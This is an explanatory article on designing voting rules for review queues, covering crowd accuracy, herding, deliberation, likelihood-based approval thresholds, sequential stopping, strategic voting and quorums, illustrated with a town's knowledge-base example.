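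The crowd was useful but fallible at judging single articles. Given two articles, only one of which the fact-checkers had called true, 26 laypeople gave the true one a higher average score 86 percent of the time. Using a fixed cutoff on that score to sort articles into true and not true gave the right answer for about 83 percent of the articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74 percent of the rest. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend using the average score to rank articles lower or higher in a news feed, where a small error does less damage than it would with a cutoff.

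*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reports a less favourable result. Ordinary Americans and professional fact-checkers gave 12,883 ratings of 135 popular articles within 72 hours of publication. *A Modest Ox*, by two of the same researchers (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021), explains that the articles came from low-quality sources known to have published false stories. The crowd's most common answer matched the fact-checkers' most common answer less than 63 percent of the time, while a single fact-checker matched the others 72.8 percent of the time. Crowds with high political knowledge reached 64 percent. The best machine-learning models that used the crowd's answers reached 68 percent, compared with 69.4 percent for a fact-checker on the same articles.

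Sanderson and Tucker give three differences that could explain the gap between the studies. The articles in their study all came from poor sources, whereas Facebook's set also included mainstream ones. Their articles were new, while many of Facebook's were months or years old, so the facts in the older articles were better established. Their raters received the whole article, while Facebook's received only the headline and first sentence. Because the studies differ in all three ways, comparing them can't show which differences caused the gap.

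For a review queue, the age of the items probably matters most. People propose new items, often before anyone has published a check, so the lower figures are the safer guide for contested claims about current events. The bus entry is much easier to judge, since a voter can look up the timetable. Voter accuracy from either study can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of item. A trial with 100 or 200 items whose answers are known would give a better estimate.

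### What a visible tally does to later votes

Many websites show a running total as votes come in. Suppose that people who are each right 60 percent of the time vote one after another on such a site. Each follows their own judgement unless one side leads by two votes, in which case they join that side. If the first two people are wrong, which happens 16 percent of the time, everyone after them is wrong too. Overall, the correct side is the first to lead by two votes with probability 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69 percent, and further votes cannot change the result. With a hidden tally, the majority of 101 such voters is right 98 percent of the time.

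A typical voter still benefits from copying the leading side, being right about 69 percent of the time instead of 60. But the group loses the information in the private judgements that people set aside.

Frey and van de Rijt (2020), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, found this pattern in people. According to the European University Institute's summary, *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), groups of 10 to 14 answered 30 questions with two possible answers each. Some groups saw how earlier members had voted and others did not. On the 25 questions that most people could answer alone, the majority was right in 179 of 200 cases with earlier votes hidden and in 160 of 200 with them visible. Individual votes were more accurate when people could see the tally, but majorities were wrong more often. In online groups of 100, majorities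 eventually recovered from early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities on difficult questions persisted.

Hidden votes did worse on the questions that most people got wrong, where the online majorities of 100 were right 9 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent when the tally was visible. Copying makes the outcome depend on a few early votes, which helps when the crowd as a whole is nearly sure to be wrong, because the early votes may happen to be right. A queue in which most voters are usually wrong needs a different procedure rather than a visible tally.

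A single vote can influence later ones. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran a randomised experiment on a news discussion site, giving some comments an artificial up-vote, some a down-vote and others nothing. Dizikes (2013), in *Views you can use?*, reports that it covered 101,281 comments over five months. An initial up-vote made the next viewer 32 percent more likely to vote up, and raised final scores by 25 percent on average. Down-votes had no lasting effect on average, because some users added more down-votes while others countered them with up-votes. Taylor (2013), one of the experimenters, adds in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the up-votes did not seem to attract a more positive set of voters, so at least part of the effect was people changing their opinion.

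A comment has no correct score, so the experiment measures herding rather than error, but herding still matters to anyone who reuses such scores. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a similar experiment on Reddit, in which votes were randomly assigned to 93,019 new posts. Posts that received an up-vote ended with significantly higher scores. GPT-2's training data included pages whose links had a score of at least three, a threshold low enough that one chance up-vote, and the votes it prompted, could decide whether a page was included.

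Letting everyone vote privately first and then showing the result doesn't remove the problem. In Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), *The Crowd Classification Problem*, groups of 20 people answered questions such as whether more or less than 60 percent of Americans think science improves their lives. They then saw one another's answers and could change their own. In the 33 groups where most people were right at first, the share of correct answers rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points. In the 26 groups where most were wrong, it fell by an average of 6.3 points. People who were wrong changed their answers more often than people who were right (21 percent versus 13 percent), but the difference was too small to overcome the majority's influence.

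In one group, 53 percent chose the wrong answer at first, and 74 percent did after seeing the votes. A simple majority would have picked the wrong answer both times, but in a queue with a higher approval threshold, a growing majority can change the decision. If 14 of 20 voters support a false entry, its 70 percent approval falls short of a 75 percent threshold. If one dissenter then sees the tally and switches, the entry passes. The higher threshold is meant to keep narrow majorities from approving entries, but showing voters the tally can widen a narrow majority enough to pass.

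*Social Influence Strengthens Crowd Wisdom Under Voting* uses computer simulations and reaches the opposite conclusion. The disagreement may be partly about what to count. Given the average changes that Becker and colleagues measured, showing voters how others voted raises the overall share of correct votes whenever the initial majority is right on more than about 40 percent of questions, as it usually will be. But it also makes wrong majorities larger, so strong agreement becomes a less useful sign that an item is good.

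### Why conferring can still help

Copying other people's votes does a lot of harm, but the evidence for keeping people apart entirely is more mixed when they are estimating numbers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Each student estimated every answer five times and earned money for being close. On some questions, students saw the others' estimates or the average of those estimates between rounds, and on others they saw neither.

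After the students saw one another's estimates, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the error of their combined answer did not fall significantly. For anyone relying on the group, this is worse than open disagreement, because close agreement suggests that the group knows the answer, when the truth was now more likely to lie at the edge of the range of answers.

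Opinions can converge without making the group more accurate. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their average is 105, so the group is off by 5. If they compare guesses and both settle on 105, each is much closer to the truth, but the average is still 105, and an observer can no longer see that their guesses had been 50 apart.

Discussion can do more than this when people exchange reasons. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested the effect of discussion on 5,180 people in an auditorium. Everyone first answered eight questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five, and each group discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

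The average of four group answers had 49.2 percent less error than the average of 1,400 individual first answers. Answers to questions the groups had not discussed improved by less than 3 percent, so a second chance to think does not explain the gain. Opinions converged within each group but moved further apart between groups, so the groups' errors partly cancelled out. Using one person's revised answer from each of several groups reduced error by an average of 26 percent compared with using the same number of people from fewer, complete groups. One or two group answers were no better than the initial answers of five or ten individuals, which shows that the advantage came from combining several small discussions.

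Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, repeated the experiment with 125 groups of four in online chat rooms and recorded what they wrote. The groups' agreed answers had a normalised error of 0.72, compared with 1.18 for the average of the same members' first answers. Some groups mainly traded numbers. Others broke the question down, for example by treating the Eiffel Tower as a 100-storey building and multiplying by the height of a storey. Breaking the question down was associated with lower error, though the correlation was modest (−0.20). The team then told some groups to break the problem down and others to combine their first estimates, and the former were more accurate. In a third experiment, people benefited from breaking the problem down together but not from doing it alone.

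How much influence each member has also matters. In 2017, Becker, Brackbill and Centola arranged people in networks that determined whose estimates they saw. Becker and colleagues report that exchanging estimates is likely to help if everyone has an equal voice, because people who are closer to the truth revise their answers less and so pull the average toward it. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, and found that the benefit of equal influence depends on how the first guesses are spread. Equal influence does better when they are more evenly spread, but when a few are far too high, they distort an equal average, and groups in which some people have more influence can do better. The Zurich students' guesses were lopsided in this way. Switzerland had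 184 people per square kilometre, but their average guess was 2,644 and their median guess was 130.

These successes involved estimating numbers, while reviewers in most queues vote yes or no. The same discussion can improve a group's average estimate and make its vote less accurate. In one group from the 2017 network experiment, people estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. After they saw one another's estimates, their average rose from 435 to 466, but the share who would have wrongly said "under 600" also rose, from 74 to 84 percent. Becker and colleagues therefore advise groups that want accuracy to discuss and average the underlying number instead of voting. If a group has to vote, they recommend that members either vote independently or discuss only facts, without stating a verdict.

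### A private vote, a discussion and a second vote

One procedure can draw on both lines of evidence. Each person first votes privately while the queue's running total stays hidden. Voters then share facts and sources, and vote privately again. They can learn something they had missed without first seeing which side is ahead. No experiment described above tested exactly this sequence on yes-or-no items, so the case for it is indirect.

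Suppose three residents first vote for the bus entry and two vote against it. Without publishing the split, the town asks all five what they know. One posts a photograph of this month's timetable, which shows a Sunday stop at the hospital, and in the second vote all five reject the entry. If the town had published the 3 to 2 split instead, one opponent might have switched, and the false entry would have passed the town's 75 percent threshold by four votes to one.

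Conferring on every item would exhaust volunteers, and most items don't need it. The outcomes below assume five independent voters, each with an accuracy of 0.8.

| First vote | Share of items | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 33% | 99.9% |
| 4 to 1 | 42% | 98% |
| 3 to 2 | 26% | 80% |

Under a simple majority, a queue that sends only the 3-to-2 items to discussion covers a quarter of the items and about 88 percent of the errors. These figures assume that voters err independently. If voters share a misconception, a bad item may pass 5 to 0 and never reach discussion, so the random audit of approved items is still necessary.

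The queue should keep both the private votes and the votes cast after discussion. Five matching votes after a discussion are weaker evidence than five matching private votes, because one persuasive member may have decided all of them. When an error would be serious, it is better to split ten people into two separate groups of five than to put them in one group, and the difference between the two groups' results is also informative.

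Removing the vote counter doesn't fully hide which side is leading, because a list sorted by approval also reveals it, as does a confidence score like the one cq attaches to each entry. The site can still show how many votes an item has, but not how they split, to help volunteers find neglected items. It can publish everything after voting closes so that outsiders can check the count. These measures don't stop people from coordinating their votes elsewhere.

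Rewards can also undo the benefit. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, participants who earned money for their own accuracy moved toward one another's answers and away from the correct one. Participants who earned money for the group's accuracy kept their answers as diverse as when they saw nobody else's. Paying or ranking reviewers by how often they vote with the majority would presumably be even worse, since it directly rewards guessing what the majority will choose.

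Where an item has a factual answer, the queue could also ask each voter for a probability from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. The designer could then see that a discussion had lowered a voter's confidence from 90 to 60, even if that voter would still have voted yes. Because the scale is bounded, one extreme answer can't distort the average as it did for Swiss population density.

### When voters ask the model they are judging

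A voter who isn't sure about an item may now ask a chatbot. If the same chatbot wrote the answer or drafted the knowledge entry under review, the voter can end up approving its mistake. Suppose five residents vote by simple majority on a false answer, and each judges correctly 80 percent of the time. If they judge independently, they approve the answer about 6 percent of the time. Now suppose each has a 40 percent chance of asking the model and voting the way it recommends, and the model again labels the answer correct. Each resident's chance of rejecting the answer falls from 80 to 48 percent, and the group approves it about 54 percent of the time.

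More voters would make this worse. With 101 voters, the false answer passes about 66 percent of the time, because the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. For people with an accuracy of *p*, that happens once the share who adopt the model's verdict exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), which is 37.5 percent at an accuracy of 0.8 and only about 17 percent at 0.6. Adopting the model's verdict also raises approval of its correct answers, from 94 to 99 percent. Overall accuracy could therefore rise even as the vote stopped catching the model's errors.

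Model suggestions built into the voting page, like iNaturalist's, have the same effect. A queue can reduce the damage by taking the first vote before showing any suggestion and by asking voters for a source that the model did not write. It can also mix in a few of the model's known mistakes. If voters approve these much more often than other false items, they are probably relying on the model.

When AI agents cast the votes, as in Johnson's simulated knowledge base, they may normally make the same mistakes. Agents that run on one model have the same weights, and models from one family often share training data and methods. If agents err on 20 percent of test items and any two err together on 16 percent, the correlation between their errors is 0.75, and ten votes are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. Letting the agents confer is unlikely to help if none of them has information that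 the others lack.

A designer can measure this correlation on test items before deciding how many agent votes to accept. Agents built on different companies' models may be less alike, but this also needs measuring because the models may have learned from much of the same text. An agent that runs the code, opens the timetable or consults a database adds evidence from outside the model, unlike further votes from the same model. Until the designer has measured the correlation, the cautious rule is to count all agents from one model family as a single vote.

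## Setting the number of votes and the approval threshold

A designer who has measured voter accuracy and estimated the share of proposed items that are good can calculate how a voting rule will perform before voting begins. Experts can estimate that share by checking a random sample of proposals. Suppose that 70 percent of proposals are good and that each voter judges any item correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the other voters. If voters in fact share mistakes, every figure below is too optimistic.

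### Six rules on the same proposals

Under a three-of-five rule, a good item passes if three, four or five of the voters judge it correctly:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205
- exactly four: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410
- all five: 0.8⁵ = 0.328

The total probability that a good item passes is 0.942. A bad item passes if at least three voters get it wrong, and the same sums with 0.8 and 0.2 swapped give a probability of 0.058. Out of 1,000 proposals, about 659 of the 700 good items pass and about 17 of the 300 bad ones. About 2.6 percent of the 677 approved items are therefore bad.

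| Rule | Good items approved | Bad items approved | Bad share of the approved pile | Good items lost per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 80.0% | 20.0% | 9.7% | 140 |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 10.4% | 4.7% | 73 |
| Three of five | 94.2% | 5.8% | 2.6% | 41 |
| Four of five | 73.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 184 |
| Five of five | 32.8% | 0.03% | 0.04% | 471 |
| Five of seven | 85.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 104 |

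Going from two of three to three of five reduces both errors but takes two more votes per item. Going from three of five to four of five takes no extra votes, but it rejects more good entries while accepting fewer bad ones. The town with the bus entry wanted five votes and 75 percent approval, which in effect meant four of five. With these voters, it would lose about a quarter of its good entries. A five-of-seven rule would reduce both errors, but it would take two more votes per item.

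The share of approved items that are bad also depends on what people propose. If only 30 percent of proposals were good, 12.5 percent of the items approved by the same voters under a three-of-five threshold would be bad. A wave of spam can therefore lower the quality of approved items even if people vote as accurately as before.

### From the cost of errors to a required lead

To choose a row of the table, the town has to quantify the harm each error does. Suppose it decides that a false entry is 20 times as harmful as a missing one.

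After the votes are in, the item has some probability of being good and some of being bad. Approving it risks the cost of a false approval, and rejecting it risks the cost of a false rejection. Approval has the lower expected cost when

P(good) / P(bad) > cost of false approval / cost of false rejection

By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the left equal the odds before anyone voted (70 to 30 here) multiplied by a likelihood ratio for each vote. That ratio is the probability of such a vote on a good item divided by its probability on a bad one. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the town should approve when

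sum of the log-likelihood ratios > ln[(cost of false approval × share bad) / (cost of false rejection × share good)]

Dietrich proves in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* that this threshold maximises expected utility when votes are independent, a condition he calls quite radical. He also shows that a group that can't agree on how bad each kind of mistake is should still add up the log-likelihood ratios and compare the total with some threshold, because the badness of mistakes and the share of good proposals affect only the height of the threshold.

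With an accuracy of 0.8, a yes vote adds ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and a no vote subtracts the same amount. The threshold is ln(20 × 0.3 / 0.7), or 2.15, so the town should approve an item that has at least two more yes votes than no votes. With five votes the lead is always an odd number, so an item needs a lead of three, or four yes votes out of five. If a false rejection counts as one unit of harm and a false approval as 20, the total harm per 1,000 proposals is 388 units when approval takes three of five votes, 224 when it takes four, and 473 when it takes all five.

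The town doesn't need to know exactly how many times worse one error is than the other. In this example, any ratio from about 10 to 37 gives a required lead of two. If both errors are equally bad, a tied proposal should pass, because 70 percent of proposals are good and a tied vote doesn't change that estimate.

The required lead is more sensitive to voter accuracy. The figures below again assume that 70 percent of proposals are good.

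| Voter accuracy | Lead required, cost ratio 5 | Lead required, cost ratio 20 | Lead required, cost ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Voters with different accuracies have different log-likelihood ratios, which is the basis for weighting votes.

### Leads and percentages

If every voter is equally accurate and the designer knows that accuracy, votes of 2–0 and 6–4 are equally strong evidence. In the 6–4 vote, the four no votes cancel four of the yes votes, leaving a lead of two. Either result raises the probability that the item is good from 70 to 97.4 percent, even though the first vote was unanimous and the second had only 60 percent approval.

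List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, traces the result to Condorcet and shows that a jury voting 507 to 493 provides stronger evidence than one voting 12 to 0, because its majority leads by 14 votes instead of 12. He argues that anyone who uses a special majority to find the truth should define it as a lead in votes, not a proportion.

A fixed percentage threshold requires too little evidence when few people vote and too much when many do. If approval instead requires a lead of two votes, the minimum is 3 to 1 among four voters, or 75 percent, but only 6 to 4 among ten and 51 to 49 among a hundred. A 75 percent threshold would require a lead of 50 among a hundred voters.

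If the approval threshold is higher than voters' accuracy, adding voters can make a good item less likely to pass. When each voter judges correctly 70 percent of the time and the threshold is 75 percent, a good item passes 53 percent of the time with five voters and about 15 percent of the time with 101. As the number of votes grows, the share approving a good item settles near 70 percent, below the threshold.

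*Are qualified majority rules special?* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) examines when a special majority is justified for a group whose members want the same thing and differ only in their judgement. The special majority most likely to give the correct decision depends on the prior bias in favour of the status quo, the members' ability and the size of the group. In the example, if only 30 percent of proposals were good, the required lead at a cost ratio of 20 would rise from two to three. Less accurate voters need a larger lead, and a larger group can reach the same lead with a smaller percentage. No single threshold, such as two thirds or 75 percent, can therefore be right for every queue.

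List's result also assumes that voters recognise good and bad items equally well, which is probably not true of reviewers who have been told to approve in doubtful cases. Suppose they approve 90 percent of good items but reject only 70 percent of bad ones. A yes vote then multiplies the odds that the item is good by 0.9/0.3, or 3, while a no vote divides them by 0.7/0.1, or 7. After a 2–0 vote, the probability that the item is good is 95 percent. After a 6–4 vote, it is 41 percent, lower than before anyone voted. With reviewers this lenient, a designer should give a no vote nearly twice the weight of a yes vote.

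### Why a 6–4 split should still cause concern

Designers seldom know how accurate voters are on a particular item, but the split in the vote gives some evidence of it. Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, assume only that voters do better than chance, and treat every accuracy from 0.5 to 1 as equally likely before the vote. They also start with even odds that the item is correct. By their formula, the majority has an 87.5 percent probability of being right after a 2–0 vote and 72.6 percent after 6–4. The probability is more than 99.9 percent after 10–0 but only about 88 percent after 56–44, even though the lead is 12 votes rather than 10.

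Differences in item difficulty have the same effect in the running example. Suppose that voter accuracy is 0.9 on the easy three quarters of the items and 0.5 on the rest. Average accuracy is still 0.8. An item with a 2–0 vote now has a 96 percent probability of being good, but one with a 6–4 vote has only a 73 percent probability, hardly more than the 70 percent before voting. About nine in ten of the items that split 6–4 come from the hard group. At a cost ratio of 20, the town should approve the 2–0 item but not the 6–4 one.

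A designer can check the queue's records for an excess of close splits, which suggests that a single accuracy figure hides a group of hard items. If accuracy were 0.8 on every item, about 12 percent of items with ten votes would end 6–4 or closer. In the mixed queue, 17 percent do. *How Many Workers to Ask?*, which studies answers on an industrial crowdsourcing platform, also finds that a task's difficulty determines how much weight each answer deserves.

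Votes on other items split because reviewers read the guidelines differently or disagree about values. The designer should send those items to discussion or to whoever writes the guidelines.

One remedy is to require a larger lead as votes accumulate. *BARS* (2026), which concerns repeated answers from language models, compares several such rules. In one, the required lead grows roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so the lead needed after 16 votes is about twice the lead needed after four. *BARS* also allows the procedure to end without a winner. A review queue can do the same by adding a third outcome, "undecided", for items that reach a maximum number of votes without a large enough lead.

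### When to stop collecting votes

Under a three-of-five rule, any votes collected after three voters agree are wasted because they can't change the result. Stopping there lowers the average from 5 votes per item to 3.6 without changing any decision. Common Voice's original rule of two matching votes saves votes in the same way.

*CrowdScreen*, by Parameswaran, Garcia-Molina and colleagues, gives a general method for finding rules that save more. Each item starts at (0, 0) on a grid and moves right one step for each no vote (*x*) and up one step for each yes vote (*y*). The designer marks every point "approve", "reject" or "continue", and voting on an item ends when it reaches a point marked "approve" or "reject". The stopping points form a diagonal line if the rule always collects four votes, and a rectangular boundary if it stops at four yes votes or four no votes.

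Two sums describe how well any such rule performs. The first is the average number of votes per item, and the second is the overall error rate:

C = Σ (x + y) × P(stop at x, y)

E = Σ P(wrong decision at x, y) × P(stop at x, y)

Both sums run over the stopping points. In an example in *CrowdScreen*, half the items are good, and voters wrongly reject 10 percent of good items and wrongly approve 20 percent of bad ones. If a rule approves an item only when two people both say yes, 5 percent of the approved items are bad. Rejecting an item with one yes and one no is wrong 36 percent of the time, but few items get this split. The overall error is 11.5 percent. Since one no vote is enough to reject an item, asking the second person only after a yes gives the same error with an average of 1.55 votes instead of 2.

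The conclusion a designer should draw at any point depends only on the numbers of votes for and against, not on the order of the votes or the rule that led there. Parameswaran and colleagues use this fact to discard most of the possible rules. The best ones they found have two stopping boundaries that rise in steps, one for approval and one for rejection, and voting continues between them. They conjecture that the best rule without random choices always has this shape.

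In one test, 60 percent of items were good, and voters wrongly approved 20 percent of bad items and wrongly rejected 25 percent of good ones. The overall error had to stay below 5 percent, with at most 14 votes per item. The best staircase rule needed about 3.85 votes per item on average. The best rule that stopped at a fixed number of yes votes or a fixed number of no votes needed about 5.6, which adds up to about 1.75 million more votes over a million items.

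Raising the limit on votes per item lowered the average number used, because a rule with a higher limit can use many votes on a few difficult items and stop sooner on the rest. Parameswaran and colleagues also found that keeping the error below 5 percent at every stopping point takes more votes than keeping it below 5 percent overall. They recommend the stricter standard when a single error could be disastrous, as in screening patients for a disease.

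When voters recognise good and bad items equally well, each of the two boundaries is a fixed lead, so voting stops once approvals or rejections are ahead by a set number of votes. This is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for quality control in the 1940s. *Filtering With the Crowd* (Groz, Levin and colleagues, 2016) works through a hard case in which half the items are good and each voter errs 40 percent of the time. A fixed vote needs 41 people to be right 90 percent of the time. Stopping once one side has 21 votes lowers the average number of votes to about 34. Stopping once one side leads by six, or taking the majority decision if neither does by 51 votes, lowers it to 23.

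The same kind of rule works well in the running example.

| Rule | Good items approved | Bad share of the approved pile | Average votes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five, always five votes | 94.2% | 2.6% | 5.0 |
| Three of five, stopping once decided | 94.2% | 2.6% | 3.6 |
| Stop when either side leads by two | 94.1% | 2.6% | 2.9 |
| Approve at a lead of three, reject at a deficit of two | 93.8% | 0.7% | 4.1 |

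The last rule suits the town, where a wrong approval is 20 times as harmful as a wrong rejection, because it requires more evidence to approve an item than to reject it. Its errors do about as much total harm as those of the five-of-seven rule, but it uses 4.1 votes per item instead of seven.

A lead rule needs a limit on the number of votes, since an item could in principle stay close to a tie forever. If voters are accurate, only about 1 percent of items are still open after eight votes under the lead-of-two rule. But a limit can slightly weaken the guarantee on errors. In one example from Groz and colleagues, with a limit of 15 votes and a maximum error of 0.75 percent, the ordinary sequential test had an error of 0.8 percent and used 6.9 votes on average. Their adapted version stayed within the maximum error and used 7.7 votes on average.

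The designer also has to set the stopping points in advance. An operator who watches the tally and closes the vote whenever yes is ahead would eventually approve 25 percent of the bad items in the example, because a bad item will sometimes lead by one. Displaying the number of votes also reveals more when voting stops at a set lead than when it stops at a set number of votes. If voting stops at a lead of two, an item still open after six votes must be tied.

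Stopping early can reduce the number of votes but take longer. In *From Discovery to Decision* (2026), language models answered each test question up to 16 times. Stopping rules reduced the number of calls, but running all 16 at once was faster than asking one at a time or in small batches. As a compromise for human voters, Parameswaran and colleagues suggest sending out a batch of requests and cancelling those still outstanding once the item is decided. For AI agents, *EMS* (2026) proposes starting with just over half of them in parallel, the smallest number that could settle the result, and adding others only while they could still change it.

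The savings from adaptive stopping depend heavily on the task. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) applied it to tests of AI models in which evaluators put each question to a model repeatedly. Across nine settings, it cut the planned trials by 57 to 97 percent and led to equivalent conclusions. His method samples more cautiously when successes are rare, because those few successes may be what matters most to the evaluator. A queue in which bad items are rare but dangerous calls for similar caution. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) extends Wald's test to voters of unequal quality and also chooses whom to ask next.

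### Unanimity and strategic votes

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that even requiring everyone to agree, which seems the safest rule, can fail to keep bad items out if voters consider when their vote would decide the outcome.

Suppose all five voters want the right decision and accept the town's 20-to-1 weighting of errors. One of them believes that an entry is false. Under unanimity, her vote affects the result only if the other four all vote yes, because a single no from them would reject the entry. If those four voted honestly, the judgements are four to one in favour, a lead of three, and the odds are 149 to 1 that the entry is true. She should therefore vote yes despite her doubts.

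If everyone reasons this way, a yes vote no longer means much. With five voters, people who think an item is bad end up approving it 18 percent of the time, just often enough that four yes votes from others no longer outweigh their own doubts. With twelve voters, they approve it 58 percent of the time.

| Rule and behaviour | Good items approved | Bad items approved |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five, honest | 32.8% | 0.03% |
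| Five of five, strategic | 40.9% | 0.49% |
| Twelve of twelve, strategic | 34.9% | 0.74% |
| Four of five, honest | 73.7% | 0.67% |

Twelve strategic voters who must all agree approve more bad items and reject more good ones than five honest voters of whom four must agree. Enlarging the group from five to twelve also lets more bad items through. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the same effect in juries, where a larger group can convict more innocent defendants.

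Laboratory groups behave this way less than the theory predicts. Anderson, Holt and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts*, put people in groups of 12 and gave each person a private clue that was right three times in four. The groups voted on whether to convict, and convicting an innocent defendant cost them more than acquitting a guilty one. Under unanimity, the theory predicts that people whose clue points to innocence will vote to convict 72 percent of the time. When everyone voted at once, they did so only 19 percent of the time. None of the 60 group votes ended in a conviction, so the groups acquitted all 21 guilty defendants.

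Convicting a defendant corresponds to approving an item, so the main danger in these groups was false rejection. If twelve honest voters are each right 75 percent of the time, they would all recognise a guilty defendant only about 3 percent of the time. Lowering the requirement to ten of twelve votes barely helped when people voted at once, and only 2 of 32 guilty defendants were convicted.

When people instead voted one after another and could see the earlier votes, they were more willing to convict against their own clue. Under the ten-of-twelve rule, these groups convicted 36 of 54 guilty defendants, but also 7 of 46 innocent ones. Copying earlier votes made it easier to reach a very high threshold, but it also let more errors through. Lowering the threshold is a better way to let good items pass than showing a running tally, because it keeps the votes independent.

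*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) disputes the theoretical case against unanimity. If jurors can communicate before they vote, or if a divided jury leads to a mistrial, then under some conditions honest voting is stable and unanimity gives the fewest errors. A review queue can imitate a mistrial by treating a divided vote as undecided and sending the item to new reviewers. The main drawbacks are then delay and extra votes, provided somebody does review the item again.

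A designer who avoids extreme thresholds has less reason to worry about strategic votes. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, prove that when everyone's vote counts equally, the best required number of yes votes is the same whether the members are honest, strategic or a mixture. The running example illustrates why members have no reason to vote dishonestly under a well-chosen rule. If approval takes four yes votes out of five, a doubter's vote matters only when the other four split 3 to 1 in favor. With her no, the yes side leads by one, and the odds that the item is good are about 9 to 1. The town requires 20 to 1, so she should vote no, as she would have done anyway.

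People of unequal ability can still gain by voting against their own judgement. In one of Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's examples, two of three members are right two thirds of the time and the other is always right. If all three vote honestly, the majority is right eight times in nine. If one of the weaker members always votes yes and the other always votes no, their votes cancel out, the expert decides, and the group is always right. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's result on the best number of votes to require also fails if voters' confidence in their opinions varies and they can choose how sure they must be before voting yes.

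### Choosing a rule and checking it

The first step is to estimate reviewers' accuracy on items with known answers, which the designer can mix unmarked into a trial queue. Accuracy should be calculated separately for good and bad items, because lenient reviewers' accuracy will differ between the two. If accuracy is near 0.8, one judgement on each of 100 bad items gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and 400 items give about 4. This precision matters because, at a cost ratio of 20, the required lead is two votes for an accuracy of 0.8 and three for 0.7. Repeated judgements on the same items also show whether some are much harder than others.

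Next, the people who run the system should settle how much worse a false entry is than a missing one, before they see how the candidate rules perform. Otherwise they may pick a convenient rule and then find a ratio that justifies it. The community can vote on the ratio, because it is a question of value. Different kinds of item can have different ratios. In the same queue, an entry about medicine doses may need a ratio of 100 to 1 and an entry about library opening hours 5 to 1. With an accuracy of 0.8, the required leads would be three votes and one vote, respectively.

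Once the designer has figures for accuracy, costs and the share of good proposals, they can calculate the required lead and choose how many votes to collect. If votes arrive one at a time, a sequential rule with a limit is the cheapest choice. If the software supports only a fixed number of votes and a percentage, the designer can convert the lead into a percentage for that number. For example, with five votes and a required lead of three, any threshold above 60 percent and up to 80 percent has the same effect.

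After the queue opens, the designer should compare its results with the forecast. In the running example, a rule requiring four approvals from five votes should approve about 52 percent of proposals. If it approves 38 percent, voter accuracy may be closer to 0.7 than 0.8, in which case about 2.4 percent of the approved items will be bad instead of 0.4 percent. People may instead be proposing worse items. An audit of approved and rejected items would distinguish between these explanations, and the designer can then recalculate the rule with the new figures.

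## Quorums, low turnout and items nobody reviews

The forecasts for the town's queue assume that every item gets the votes it needs, but in practice many items get two votes or fewer. A quorum protects against decisions by a handful of people. Without one, three friends could adopt a principle for the whole town's assistant. In a review queue, a quorum also protects against decisions based on too little evidence, although a rule that requires a lead of three already does that, because a lead of three takes at least three votes.

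The price is that a good item can fail because nobody looked at it. Some quorums also give opponents a reason not to vote.

### Participation quorums and approval quorums

A participation quorum requires a minimum number of people to vote, while an approval quorum requires a minimum number to vote in favour. Under both, the yes side must also win the vote. Referendums typically set a participation quorum at half of the electorate and an approval quorum at 25 to 40 percent, according to *What are the best quorum rules?* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019).

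Suppose 1,000 people can vote on a proposal, a simple majority decides, and the participation quorum is 40 percent, or 400 votes. If 350 people vote for the proposal and 100 against, turnout is 450 and it passes, but if the 100 opponents stay home, turnout is 350 and it fails. With 350 votes in favour, the proposal passes if between 50 and 349 opponents vote, and fails if fewer do. Opponents who doubt they can find 350 votes therefore do better by not voting.

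With an approval quorum of 30 percent, the 350 yes votes meet the quorum whether or not the opponents vote, so opponents can defeat the proposal only by outvoting its supporters. With an approval quorum of 40 percent, the proposal fails whether or not the opponents vote.

The town's queue has this flaw. It requires five votes and 75 percent approval. Suppose the bus entry had four votes in favour when the last resident voted against it. That vote would have met the quorum, and the entry would have passed with 80 percent approval. If the resident had not voted, the entry would have stayed in the queue. The town could fix this by requiring four yes votes instead of five votes of any kind, and keeping the 75 percent threshold.

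### Evidence on staying home

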